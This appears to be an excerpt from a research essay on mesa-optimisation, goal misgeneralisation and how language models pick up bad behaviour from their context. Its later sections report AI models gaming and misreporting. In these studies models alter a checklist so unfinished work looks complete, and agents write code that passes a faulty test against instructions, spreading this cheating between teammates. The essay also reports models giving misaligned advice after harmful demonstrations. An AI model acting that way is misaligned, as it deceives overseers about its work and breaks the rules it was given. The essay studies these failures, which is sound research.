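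Some participants in the debate therefore thought the regression results had little to do with the danger. Others replied that an optimiser need not seek outcomes in the world, since that requirement would exclude ordinary gradient descent. Both points are right, because whether a model optimises is a separate question from what it optimises for. The regression results are evidence on the first question. They weaken the claim that training would never find an inner optimisation algorithm because such algorithms are too awkward for a network to implement, but they provide no evidence about whether training would favour one that pursues outcomes.

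### Steering without searching

The definition may also be too narrow. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, objected in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that it covers only one of two kinds of optimisation. In *selection*, a process can generate many options, evaluate each one and output the best, as when someone tries out many settings for a network before using any. In *control*, a system gets only one run at the real situation, and every action counts. Demski's main example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which might use a simple model of its target's motion and calculate its course from formulas. Such a missile would have no goal under the definition because it doesn't search, even though it steers effectively towards its target.

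Control systems can contain selection. Playing chess is a control task because a program has to play each game well from beginning to end, but the program chooses its moves by selecting among possible continuations. Demski counts the bandit problem as control because each pull brings a real reward or loss as well as information.

In 2020 Demski applied the distinction to trained models. A *mesa-searcher* runs an internal optimisation algorithm such as a planner. A *mesa-controller* is any trained model that steers effectively towards an objective, whether it searches, works like a thermostat or has memorised actions that work. Demski reports in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* that Richard Ngo pointed out that this definition includes every highly competent policy. Demski responded by excluding models that are "totally myopic". An excellent question-answering system that considers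 nothing beyond its current answer isn't systematically steering the world, even if its answers are bad. Demski did not settle on an exact definition of myopia.

Demski argues that a model without search is no less of a concern, because if a searcher and a controller are equally effective at causing harm, their internal algorithms make no difference to the harm. The usual reply is that there is no reason to expect a network to memorise effective strategies for an objective it was never trained on, whereas a searcher can find new ones. This reply works for a controller that consists of memorised actions, but it is less convincing for an inner learner. A bandit agent, for example, doesn't need a stored strategy for each new pair of arms. It learns which arm gives more reward and chooses it, so it can be effective in cases that training never covered, provided they resemble the training tasks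 closely enough for its learning rule to work.

Demski also doubts that "search" has a clear meaning. Methods range from trying every option, which is clearly a search, to looking up a memorised answer, which clearly isn't. In between are searches guided by rules of thumb, methods like Newton's that improve a guess in a few well-chosen steps, and formulas that give the solution directly. The coin predictor is close to the formulas, and the in-context regressors are near Newton's method. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* similarly predicts that real mesa-optimizers will be a messy combination of heuristics and search-like abilities spread through the network, which would improve gradually as models become more capable. If that's right, researchers who look only for a tidy search algorithm will miss most of them.

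### A network that plans its pushes

The most detailed evidence of a learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid of walls until every box is on a target square. The player can't pull, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network called the DRC that plays the game well. Its training was model-free, meaning that the network had no built-in model of the game or planning algorithm. Nevertheless, its solve rate rose by 4.7% when it received the first view of a level ten times before moving, which gave it more time to compute.

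That suggests planning, but a collection of learned rules of thumb might also benefit from extra time. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore looked inside the network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions.

To look for plans, Bush and colleagues trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read the network's activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, if it ever did. Another predicted how the agent would next step onto it. These probes did far better than probes that received only the board, so the network had already largely worked out its future moves. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, they could see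 plans form, with several paths growing at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets. In one level, the network began planning an obvious route, detected that it was blocked and formed a longer one.

Information in a network's activations may play no part in its behaviour, as with the counts that could be read from the untrained LSTM. Bush and colleagues ruled this out for their agent's plans by altering them inside the network, which changed what the agent did.

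Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a DRC network of the same design. Part of its memory consists of grids of numbers that match the board, and each of these grids stands for a direction. A high number on some square of a "right" grid means that a box on that square will go right. The network builds a plan in roughly this way:

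1. It marks the first few squares of possible paths next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Its weights extend each path by a square at a time. They prefer to continue straight and turn when they can't.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which the same weights spread back along the path. This erases a path that leads nowhere and lets another one take over.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, the one with the higher number suppresses the other.

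Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether these grids matter by deleting what they had stored from earlier steps. Deleting this from all 59 grids that hold paths lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Deleting it from the other 37 grids lowered the rate by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for a random 37 of the path grids. The researchers could also make the agent take a different action they chose in 88% of cases by editing the numbers for box and agent movements. The agent had trained only on 10×10 boards, and its plans faded on longer routes, so they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4. The agent then solved a 40×40 level. This is only one level, but they would have been unlikely to find such a simple fix if their account of the mechanism were wrong.

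They think this establishes that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. The network does seem to meet the search half of the definition, since it builds candidate paths and discards some of them before it acts. Whether it has an explicit objective is more doubtful. The numbers in the grids work somewhat like scores for possible moves, with high scores coming from targets. But the training reward also included a penalty of 0.1 for every step, and the grids don't record the length of a path. The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because the shorter one is the first to connect a box with a target. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make it take the longer one.

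So the network prefers short routes because of the timing of its search, and no objective inside it includes length. A strict reader of Hubinger and colleagues could say that the network explicitly represents only part of what it achieves. It is still the best-documented case of a learned search for ways to change a situation, even if the situation is a small puzzle. The DRC's design probably helped, because its memory has the same layout as the board and it computes for several rounds before each move.

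The Sokoban agent, however, is not an inner learner in any obvious sense. It can see the whole board and the rules never change, so it doesn't have to learn anything about a level by experience. Extra time helps because the agent can compute more, even though it gets no new information. A model can therefore have either ability without the other, since the coin predictor learns but does not search.

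### Four models compared

The answer to whether a model is a mesa-optimizer depends on which part of the idea one cares about:

| Model | Learns from experience with fixed weights? | Searches for what scores well on an explicit objective? | Can someone give it a new objective without retraining? | Steers towards outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian coin predictor | Yes | No, it updates two counts | No | No |
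| Bandit agent | Yes | Unknown, since stored actions would look the same | Yes, through its reward input | Yes |
| In-context regressor | Yes | Partly, since several layers can reduce an error step by step | No, it always fits by the same measure of error | No |
| Sokoban agent | No | Mostly, though its objective is only partly explicit | Only by moving the targets | Yes |

The bandit agent's entry in the fourth column reflects how it uses rewards, even though nobody has found an objective inside it. The agent receives its rewards as an input and favours whatever that input marks as good, so inverted rewards would lead it to the wrong arm. Someone who controls the reward input can therefore redirect the agent more easily than anyone could redirect the regressor, even though the regressor's weights come much closer to a known optimisation algorithm.

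None of the inner learners in the table clearly meets the 2019 definition, and the model that comes closest isn't an inner learner. Large language models are harder to classify than any of these four. They are given new tasks in their context, so they have something to learn, and many now work as agents whose actions have lasting effects. They may well combine learning with search. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it an open question whether such agents internally optimise for a goal, and the method that worked for Sokoban relied on a small network whose memory could be matched to the board square by square.

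## What would an inner learner aim at in situations unlike its training?

An inner learner that does badly after a distribution shift may have the wrong prior, an update rule that no longer works, or the wrong objective. The predictor that allowed only slopes of 0.5 and 2 had the wrong prior for a line with slope 1.5, so it kept predicting 2 however many examples it saw. The attention layer with a built-in step size had an update rule that failed on larger inputs, so it predicted 12 where the examples implied 6. A better learner would have avoided both errors, the first with a wider prior and the second with an update rule that worked on more inputs.

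If an inner learner has the wrong objective, learning faster makes the result worse, because the learner figures out how a new situation works and then uses that knowledge for something its developers don't want. An incompetent agent can also cause serious accidents, but it doesn't steer towards them. As Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

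### Red doors and a flashing light

Hubinger and colleagues give an example of a wrong objective. An agent gets a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training is red, so aiming for doors and aiming for red things earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and a few red objects that aren't doors, the agent may go to a blue door, go to a red object, or do nothing sensible. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer *pseudo-aligned* if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not in every situation it could meet later.

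An agent that seeks red things doesn't need to learn anything at run time, because its goal is already in its weights. An inner learner can make a related mistake about which of its inputs to learn from. The following bandit problem is a hypothetical example.

Suppose that in every training task one arm gives a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, and that a light flashes with every reward and at no other time. The agent receives both signals, so it could keep the running score described earlier by counting either rewards or flashes. Because rewards and flashes always coincide in training, both versions choose the same arms and average about 74 rewards in 100 pulls. The reward favours neither version, so which one the network learns depends on which signal it happens to pick up more easily.

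Now suppose the signals come apart. One arm gives a reward 75% of the time but a flash only 25% of the time, and the other arm does the reverse. The agent that counts flashes picks the arm that flashes more 50% of the time on its first pull, 84% on its fourth, 95% on its tenth and 99% on its twentieth. Meanwhile, its chance of a reward falls from 50% to about 25%. These are the average totals over 100 pulls:

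| Agent | Rewards in training | Rewards once the signals come apart |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 50 | 50 |
| Stays after a flash, otherwise switches | 62 | 38 |
| Keeps a running score of flashes | 74 | 26 |
| Keeps a running score of rewards | 74 | 74 |

Of the two agents that follow the light, the better learner earns more reward in training but less afterwards, when both do worse than an agent that chooses at random.

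More experience doesn't correct the mistake, because the agent ignores the one input that would reveal it. Each pull only improves its estimate of which arm flashes more. Bayes' rule doesn't help either, because a flash without a reward has probability zero in training, which leaves the posterior undefined (zero divided by zero). Both versions of the agent are Bayes-optimal for the training tasks, but that doesn't determine what either should do when it sees such a flash.

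### Agents that went to the wrong place

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate it experimentally in deep reinforcement learning. In their version of the video game CoinRun, an agent earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

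Another agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening the chests. Its training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so another key was always worth picking up. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

A single agent can contain two different wrong goals. The CoinRun agent had one component that estimated future reward and another that chose actions. The estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases. So reading an agent's reward estimates may not reveal what it will do.

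Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. They calculate whether pursuing some reward explains an agent's path better than following a fixed routine with no goal. In a small grid world, one policy reliably went to the goal's old location, and the method gave a 99.99% probability that it was pursuing a goal. The probability was 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and got lost elsewhere. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

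### Following a bad guide

The networks in those experiments had no memory, so they couldn't learn during a level. The Cultural General Intelligence Team (2022) ran a more relevant test in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*. They trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a simulated 3D world, in an order that changed from episode to episode. The agent gained 1 point for each correct sphere and lost 1 point for each wrong one. With five spheres, a random guess at the order is right one time in twelve.

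In training, a scripted expert often showed the agent the correct order and then disappeared partway through. The trained agent, with its weights fixed, could follow an expert through a world it had never seen and then repeat the route alone. It also learned from a human player's demonstrations. The agent is clearly an inner learner, and its memory state holds the order for the current episode.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it and kept losing points. Over 100 runs with each kind of partner, the agent scored far worse with the anti-expert than a random policy would have. An agent that stood still or wandered would usually have ended with 0 or 1 point. When Shah and colleagues instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near one edge of the map.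 This was ordinary incompetence, and it did much less damage.

The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information to notice the problem. A good learner would have followed the anti-expert at first, seen the penalty and started to explore. But in training the partner had always been right, so penalties had never been a reason to stop following it. The partner's route played the same role as the flashing light.

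However, the agent may behave this way for either of two reasons. It may treat following its partner as the goal, or it may use the partner only as evidence about the order, with a prior so confident that no number of penalties can override it. In the second case, the agent has the right objective and the wrong prior, but its skill at copying still does harm. The two failures are therefore harder to distinguish in practice than in the bandit example. It would help to know whether the same agent responds to penalties by trying a different order when it has no partner from the start.

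Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't settle this. It requires that the agent could do the intended task in the new situation, perhaps after a little tuning, and that its behaviour fits some other goal, whether or not that goal exists anywhere inside the network.

An agent's own success can also cause the shift. In another of their environments, agents collected apples for points while monsters chased them, and could pick up shields that destroyed a monster on contact. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps almost always faced monsters, so they learned to value shields highly. In episodes of 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when they could have been collecting apples. A test no longer than the training episodes would have missed this problem. Agents trained on 100 steps had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and they behaved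 almost exactly like agents trained on 200.

### A goal learned from the prompt

In all these cases, gradient descent produced the wrong goal, but an inner learner can also pick up a wrong goal from its context. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten worked examples of a computer helping a user evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3. In each example, the computer asked the user for the values of exactly two unknown letters and then gave the answer.

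Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns well, but when there were none, as in 6 + 2, it generated needless questions such as "What's 6?" The prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known. But the examples fitted the goals "ask for what you need" and "ask something before you answer" equally well, and Gopher's behaviour matched the second.

This mistake is harmless, but it shows that goal misgeneralisation can happen at two levels. Outer training can produce a learner that learns from the wrong signal, and even a seemingly sound learner can infer the wrong goal from a few examples. Developers can test for the first problem before release, but the second depends on what users put in the prompt.

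### Which goal does training produce?

Varying the right features of the training environment often prevents these failures. The CoinRun levels already differed in layout, obstacles and enemies, which made the agent skilful but didn't teach it to pursue the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going to it. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere.

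A few examples that distinguish the two goals won't always be enough, because they have little effect on the average reward. Suppose following the light and following the reward require different choices in 1% of the training bandits. The agent that follows the light then averages about 73.5 rewards, compared with 74 for the agent that follows the reward. A training process that gets close to the maximum average without reaching it could produce either agent.

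*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies an alternative, which is to train an agent to minimise its worst regret. *Regret* is the difference between the most an agent could have earned in an environment and what it did earn. An agent that follows the light has a regret of about 48 rewards in the 1% of bandits where the signals disagree, and this training gives that regret full weight however rare those bandits are. The paper proves that approximately maximising the average reward can lead to goal misgeneralisation, whereas approximately minimising the worst expected regret can't. In randomly generated grid worlds, maximising the average reward did lead to it. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, although they didn't always find a policy that minimises the worst regret. They also work only if developers think to include some training environments in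 which the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour.

Developers who can't rule out a wrong goal might still be able to predict it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects in small mazes. Twelve agents trained on only one target object, such as a red cross, while the other 96 also had a second stage of training with a new target. They tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

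The agents' choices between two objects were fairly consistent, even though they had never had to make such a choice in training. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, as in chess ratings. For 89.7% of the pairs they had held back, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

The agents kept goals from the first stage of training through the second, even when the two targets had nothing in common. When the targets shared a feature, such as being red, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about whatever was new. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change what an agent ended up pursuing. Brown and Young used these regularities to build a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history with good accuracy.

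Their agents usually favoured shape over colour. One of Langosco and colleagues' agents, trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, favoured colour. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Both preferences are systematic, but a rule of thumb from one set-up can fail in another. Neither experiment required agents to learn while running, so these results don't show whether the choice of a learning signal, such as a reward or a light, follows similar rules.

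### What evolution seems to show

The best-known example of an inner learner with aims of its own is the human brain. Hubinger and colleagues describe evolution as a base optimizer that selects organisms for how well they spread their genes. It produced brains, which learn within a lifetime and pursue goals such as food, comfort and friendship. Few people care how common their genes are, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an "evocative analogy", and to some extent as proof that an optimizer can produce a learner with different aims, but they don't expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny.

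The analogy suggests one reason the two objectives might differ. An animal can't learn from its number of descendants, because that information arrives too late. It needs signals available while it is learning, such as sweetness or pain. In support, Langosco and colleagues cite work by Singh and colleagues showing that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward if they train on a substitute that gives more frequent feedback.

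Some artificial inner learners don't have this problem. A language model that predicts text sees the actual next word, which also determines its training loss, and the bandit agents receive their reward as an input. But a model working for a customer usually gets no reward signal. If it learns on the job, it has to go by things like error messages, passed tests and the customer's reactions. These probably agree with the training objective most of the time, as sweetness once did with nutrition.

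### Was evolution a special case?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that we should give no weight to the comparison with evolution. The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not. People who expect it often point to humans, whose abilities grew enormously in a very short time by evolutionary standards.

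Pope replies that this happened because evolution was so weak compared with the learning it created. If a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step of evolution. In most species, this learning disappeared when the animal died. Humans began to pass some of it on through culture, and Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than evolution.

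For AI to repeat this by the same mechanism, Pope says, developers would have to do three things:

- build an inner optimiser whose objective doesn't mention human values;
- give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process;
- let it run without supervision.

Such an imbalance would also waste computing power. The meta-learning method MAML originally used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop than in its outer loop, and later work got about the same performance with almost no inner-loop computation.

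The contrast with evolution is even stronger for in-context learning. When a language model trains on a passage, the loss covers its prediction of every word, so gradient descent acts on each step of what the model learns from that passage. Evolution acted only on whether an animal survived and reproduced, after a billion steps of learning. Because gradient descent uses so much more information, it has far more opportunity to shape what the inner learner responds to.

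*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* objects that Pope's account of evolutionary history is misleading, and disputes its central claim that other animals lose everything they learn when they die. If other animals pass on some of what they learn, cultural transmission alone can't explain why humans pulled ahead. This objection matters more for how suddenly abilities might grow than for what an inner learner would aim at.

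Jacob Cannell disputes the analogy in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. By evolution's own measure, human intelligence was a huge success, because there are now so many of us. Cannell argues that if brains often turned against reproduction as they became more intelligent, the historical record should contain clever species that died out for this reason, and it doesn't seem to. This is a fair correction to the claim that humans have abandoned evolution's objective, but success so far shows only that the substitutes have mostly kept working. The agent that follows the light also does very well until the light no longer leads to the reward, and humans have only very recently had effective contraception, which separates sex from reproduction.

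Pope also argues that modern people learned from scratch in the modern world, rather than training in the ancestral environment and then moving to a new one, so comparing them with their ancestors means comparing two training runs. This is a good reason to distrust the evolution analogy for ordinary networks, but a weaker one for inner learners, because they also start afresh. The bandit agent begins each task with an empty memory. Its weights correspond to the genome and its time on the task to a lifetime, although its outer process is far stronger than evolution.

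### Does more learning at run time weaken the objection?

Longer reasoning and notes kept between sessions somewhat affect Pope's argument, because they increase how much a model learns between outside corrections. But models still take far fewer learning steps between corrections than a brain does. If each word piece counts as one step, an agent that reads a million of them takes less than a thousandth of the steps Pope estimates for a brain. Training can also act on the reasoning itself, and a language model, unlike a newborn, starts each task with a great deal of knowledge about what people want.

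These advantages apply mainly during training. After release, a model with fixed weights gets no further corrections from gradient descent, however much it learns. If its notes persist, later sessions can build on earlier ones, much as generations do in human culture. Pope acknowledges a related risk, that an AI system that keeps refining its own training data could enter "strange feedback loops" that lead it away from human values, but considers it manageable.

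Run-time learning also tends to correct false beliefs but not wrong objectives. When an agent has a false belief about its surroundings, its plans fail and it can learn from the failure. A wrong objective produces no such signal, because the agent is doing well by its own standard. Some people therefore expect abilities to carry over to new situations better than good objectives do. Others expect the reverse, because it is easier to learn what people want than how to achieve it. Most people, for example, can't design a new virus but know they don't want one released. Both could be right, since an agent can know what people want without acting on it, just as the agent that followed the anti-expert received every penalty but didn't use them.

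Developers can supply the missing corrections by watching a model in use and retraining it, which evolution could not do. But corrections can come too late. In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned rewards by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly as their number fell. Its weights kept changing throughout the experiment. As the agent became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out and the agent never recovered.

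## Does a model with fixed weights pick up bad behaviour while it is in use?

A developer can keep a language model's weights fixed after release but has little control over what the model reads. In experiments since 2024, some models have given harmful advice after reading a few harmful answers, or started to cheat after seeing another agent cheat.

Bad behaviour that appears during use has two possible explanations. The model may have learned something new from its context, such as a trick for passing a test. Or it may have recognised a role it already knew, such as a reckless adviser, and continued to play it. In the second case, the context triggered behaviour the model had already learned in training.

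### How to tell learning from recognition

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separated recognising a task from learning one, using harmless tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. The first control gave the example reviews random labels. These labels still reveal that the task is to judge sentiment, but not which reviews are positive, so any success above chance must come from recognising the task. The second control replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols and removed all hints about the task, so a model had to learn what each symbol stood for.

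With random labels, even the smallest models did better than chance on average across 16 datasets, and neither more examples nor a larger model helped much. When the labels were arbitrary symbols, large models improved steadily with more examples, but small ones did not. Large models therefore seem both to recognise tasks they already know and to learn new ones from the examples.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the second control isn't conclusive, because a model might translate the symbols back into concepts it already has. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (2024) similarly argues that learning such labels may just be a form of retrieval. Some evidence also comes from inside the models. Each attention layer contains several units called heads. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025), Yang, Cho and Inoue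 found that the heads that recognise the set of possible labels are largely different from those that pick the right one.

For roles, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, express recognition as Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{role} \mid \text{examples})}{P(\text{usual} \mid \text{examples})} = \frac{P(\text{role})}{P(\text{usual})} \times \frac{P(\text{examples} \mid \text{role})}{P(\text{examples} \mid \text{usual})}$$

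Suppose a callous character starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 against the usual assistant, and each callous answer in the prompt is four times as likely to come from that character as from the assistant. The character's probability is then 6% after three such answers, 51% after five and 94% after seven, so the model seems unaffected at first and then changes abruptly.

Bigelow and colleagues used a version of the formula in which each further example counts for less than the one before, and fitted it to real models. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 yes-or-no answers in the style of one of five personas, such as a narcissist. They also pushed the model's activations towards or away from the persona, which in their formula changes the starting odds. They left some strengths of this push out of the fitting, and the formula's predictions for those strengths had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's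 behaviour.

An abrupt change doesn't prove recognition, though. A learner that uses Bayes' rule to choose between two possible rules would produce the same curve. These differences are more useful:

| | If the model learned something new | If it recognised a role |
|---|---|---|
| Can a short description of the behaviour replace the examples? | Only if it contains the same information | Yes |
| Does it matter whether the context presents the behaviour as something to continue? | Not much | A lot |
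| Where will the behaviour appear next? | Where the new information is useful | Wherever the role would act differently |

### Harmful answers in a prompt

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly on unrelated topics, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Afonin and colleagues reported in 2025 that examples in a prompt can have the same effect without changing the weights. They explained it as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that telling the model to prioritise the context made the misalignment worse.

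Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* that such prompts both expose the model to harmful text and give it a pattern to continue. To separate these effects, Liu and colleagues kept the harmful answers the same and changed only their presentation. Each prompt contained eight pieces of bad advice, about either risky investments or extreme sports. In one version the advice appeared as demonstrations of how an assistant answers, and in the other as excerpts from documents to consult. The model then answered 64 questions, most on other subjects, and another model judged whether each answer was misaligned.

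With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the misalignment rate was below 1% when the model was given documents. With demonstrations, it was 30.0 percentage points higher for finance and 31.6 points higher for sports. The rate was higher with demonstrations for all ten sets of advice in each domain, and people who rated a sample of the answers without knowing which condition each came from also found this difference.

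Further controls favour recognition of a role:

- Putting the same advice in question-and-answer form had no effect when a label marked it as negative examples or as other people's cases.
- A request to continue in the style of the documents raised misalignment to 54.3% in both domains. With safe documents of the same length and style, the rate stayed at zero.
- A description of the behaviour could replace the examples.

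The last result is hard to explain if the model has to learn from the advice itself. But Liu and colleagues note that ordinary instruction-following also predicts much of this pattern, since a model that continues harmful text will produce more of it. Their data don't identify a mechanism inside the model.

A more direct test is how far the behaviour spreads. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how similar a model's internal representation of each question was to its representation of the harmful training data. After fine-tuning, the model's answers tended to be less harmful when the question was less similar to that data (average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness). There was no such trend when a prompt gave the model an evil persona. Fine-tuning therefore behaved more like learning, which generalises best to similar cases,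 while the persona affected answers regardless of similarity.

Liu and colleagues ran a rough version of this test by leaving out every question related to money, physical risk, medicine or law-breaking. The misalignment rate after financial demonstrations was then 28.6%, compared with about 30% on the full set. The rate hardly fell, as one would expect if the model were playing a role.

The result was different when a search system picked the documents from a collection that was half harmful and half safe. When asked to continue in the documents' style, Gemini gave unsafe answers to 18.8% of the questions about finance, but 4.5% of its answers to the broad set of questions were misaligned. Perhaps a mixture of careful and reckless advice is weak evidence that the adviser is reckless, although it still affects what the model says about investments.

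A model can recognise only roles it has already learned, and these probably include many bad ones. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied internal features that fine-tuning on harmful data strengthens, and traced them to web documents with recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature made otherwise well-behaved models misaligned in up to 62% of cases. This suggests that even fine-tuning works partly through familiar characters. Li and colleagues, however, argue that fine-tuning differs fundamentally from a change of persona.

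The effect of harmful demonstrations also depends on the model. Liu and colleagues found the effect in Gemini and Grok 4.1, but not in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. When the bad advice appeared as the output of a software tool, Gemini still followed a request to continue it, while Grok almost never did. In Gemini, the effect was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer prompts as the model refused more often. Neither explanation predicts this weakening on its own, but a long series of harmful answers may also be evidence that someone is trying to manipulate the model.

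### Trying again for a better score

A model can also go wrong without seeing a bad example, by trying to satisfy flawed feedback, which researchers call *in-context reward hacking*. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which one copy of GPT-3.5 rewrote college application essays while a second copy scored them and suggested changes. Over five rounds, the second copy's scores rose well above those of human readers, who thought the essays got slightly worse at the end. GPT-4 showed less reward hacking.

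The gap between the judge's scores and the humans' could mean that the writer had learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, but more likely the judge was continuing a familiar kind of conversation, in which every draft is better than the last. A third copy of the model, which scored each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, roughly agreed with the humans. An essay that exploited a weakness in GPT-3.5 should have fooled that copy too. The gap also became insignificant when the writer and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds.

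McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, studied more serious misbehaviour. In their main task, a model could earn its reward only by altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 separate attempts. When it could see its low reward, reflect on how to improve and try again, it altered the checklist in 2% of runs. For the other models, the rate rose from nearly zero to as much as 97%.

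There were no successes in 10,000 attempts, so luck over a few extra tries is unlikely to explain the result. The reward gave the model new information, that an honest report scores badly, but the repeated request to do better may also have suggested a role in which only the score matters. McKee-Reid and colleagues didn't vary the rewards while keeping that request the same, so they can't separate the two effects. Kwon and colleagues found that false rewards often worked about as well as true ones on ordinary tasks. Another useful test would be to follow the dishonest attempt with a task that the model can complete honestly. A model that had learned only that honesty scores badly on the checklist should work honestly on the new task, while one that had adopted a score-chasing role might still act dishonestly.

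A coding study from February 2026 provides better evidence of learning. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, asked models to write a program and then revise it up to eight times. After each attempt the model saw one test that its program had failed. For each of 184 problems, the researchers had swapped the expected answers of two tests, so some of the feedback was wrong. They measured how often the programs were actually correct:

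| Model | First attempt | After one revision | After two | After eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4% | 71.4% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9% | 60.5% | 59.7% | 51.2% |

With correct tests, Claude's programs improved from one revision to the next. The request to revise was the same with correct and incorrect tests, so a role such as "programmer fixing a bug" can't by itself explain why the programs got better in one case and worse in the other. The models were using information from the tests, some of which was false.

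In one case, a model had to recognise prime numbers, and a corrupted test required 0 to count as prime. The model added a special rule for 0. Such explicit exceptions were fairly rare in most models. More often, the model decided that it had misunderstood the problem and began to solve a different one. Calling this "reward hacking" is harsh, since a programmer who trusts the tests might do the same.

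The models lacked a sensible way to weigh the feedback against the problem statement and their earlier results. GPT-5 tended to satisfy whichever test it had seen last, so it often undid a bad change as soon as a correct test appeared. This resembles the bandit agent that stays with the same arm after a reward and switches otherwise. Claude more often kept its mistakes and added to them.

How much a model relies on feedback depends on the outer training process. After reinforcement learning on revising programs, in which the tests were always correct, the number of cases where Qwen3 8B followed a false test rose from 229 to 855. When Chen and colleagues included corrupted tests in the training, the number was only 85. Similarly, the agent that followed an anti-expert had earlier been trained with a guide that was always right.

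### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work in teams often read each other's work, so one agent's behaviour becomes part of another's context. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested what happens when some of that work is dishonest. The 17 preregistered experiments used 20,111 agents based on six frontier models, and most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

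Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. Agents had instructions to report an impossible task and not to write code just to pass the test. Only 7% of agents working alone broke this rule. In teams that shared a record of their submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

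Vaid considers two explanations, which are close to learning and recognition. The record may supply a *method*, because it shows working code that passes the faulty test. It may also act as *permission*, by indicating that this is a team in which cheating is acceptable. Several comparisons help to separate them:

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A cheat from an unnamed source, with no sign of approval | 20% | 7% without it |
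| A statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted, but no cheat | 44% | 6% without the statement |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% | 96% without the note |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% | – |

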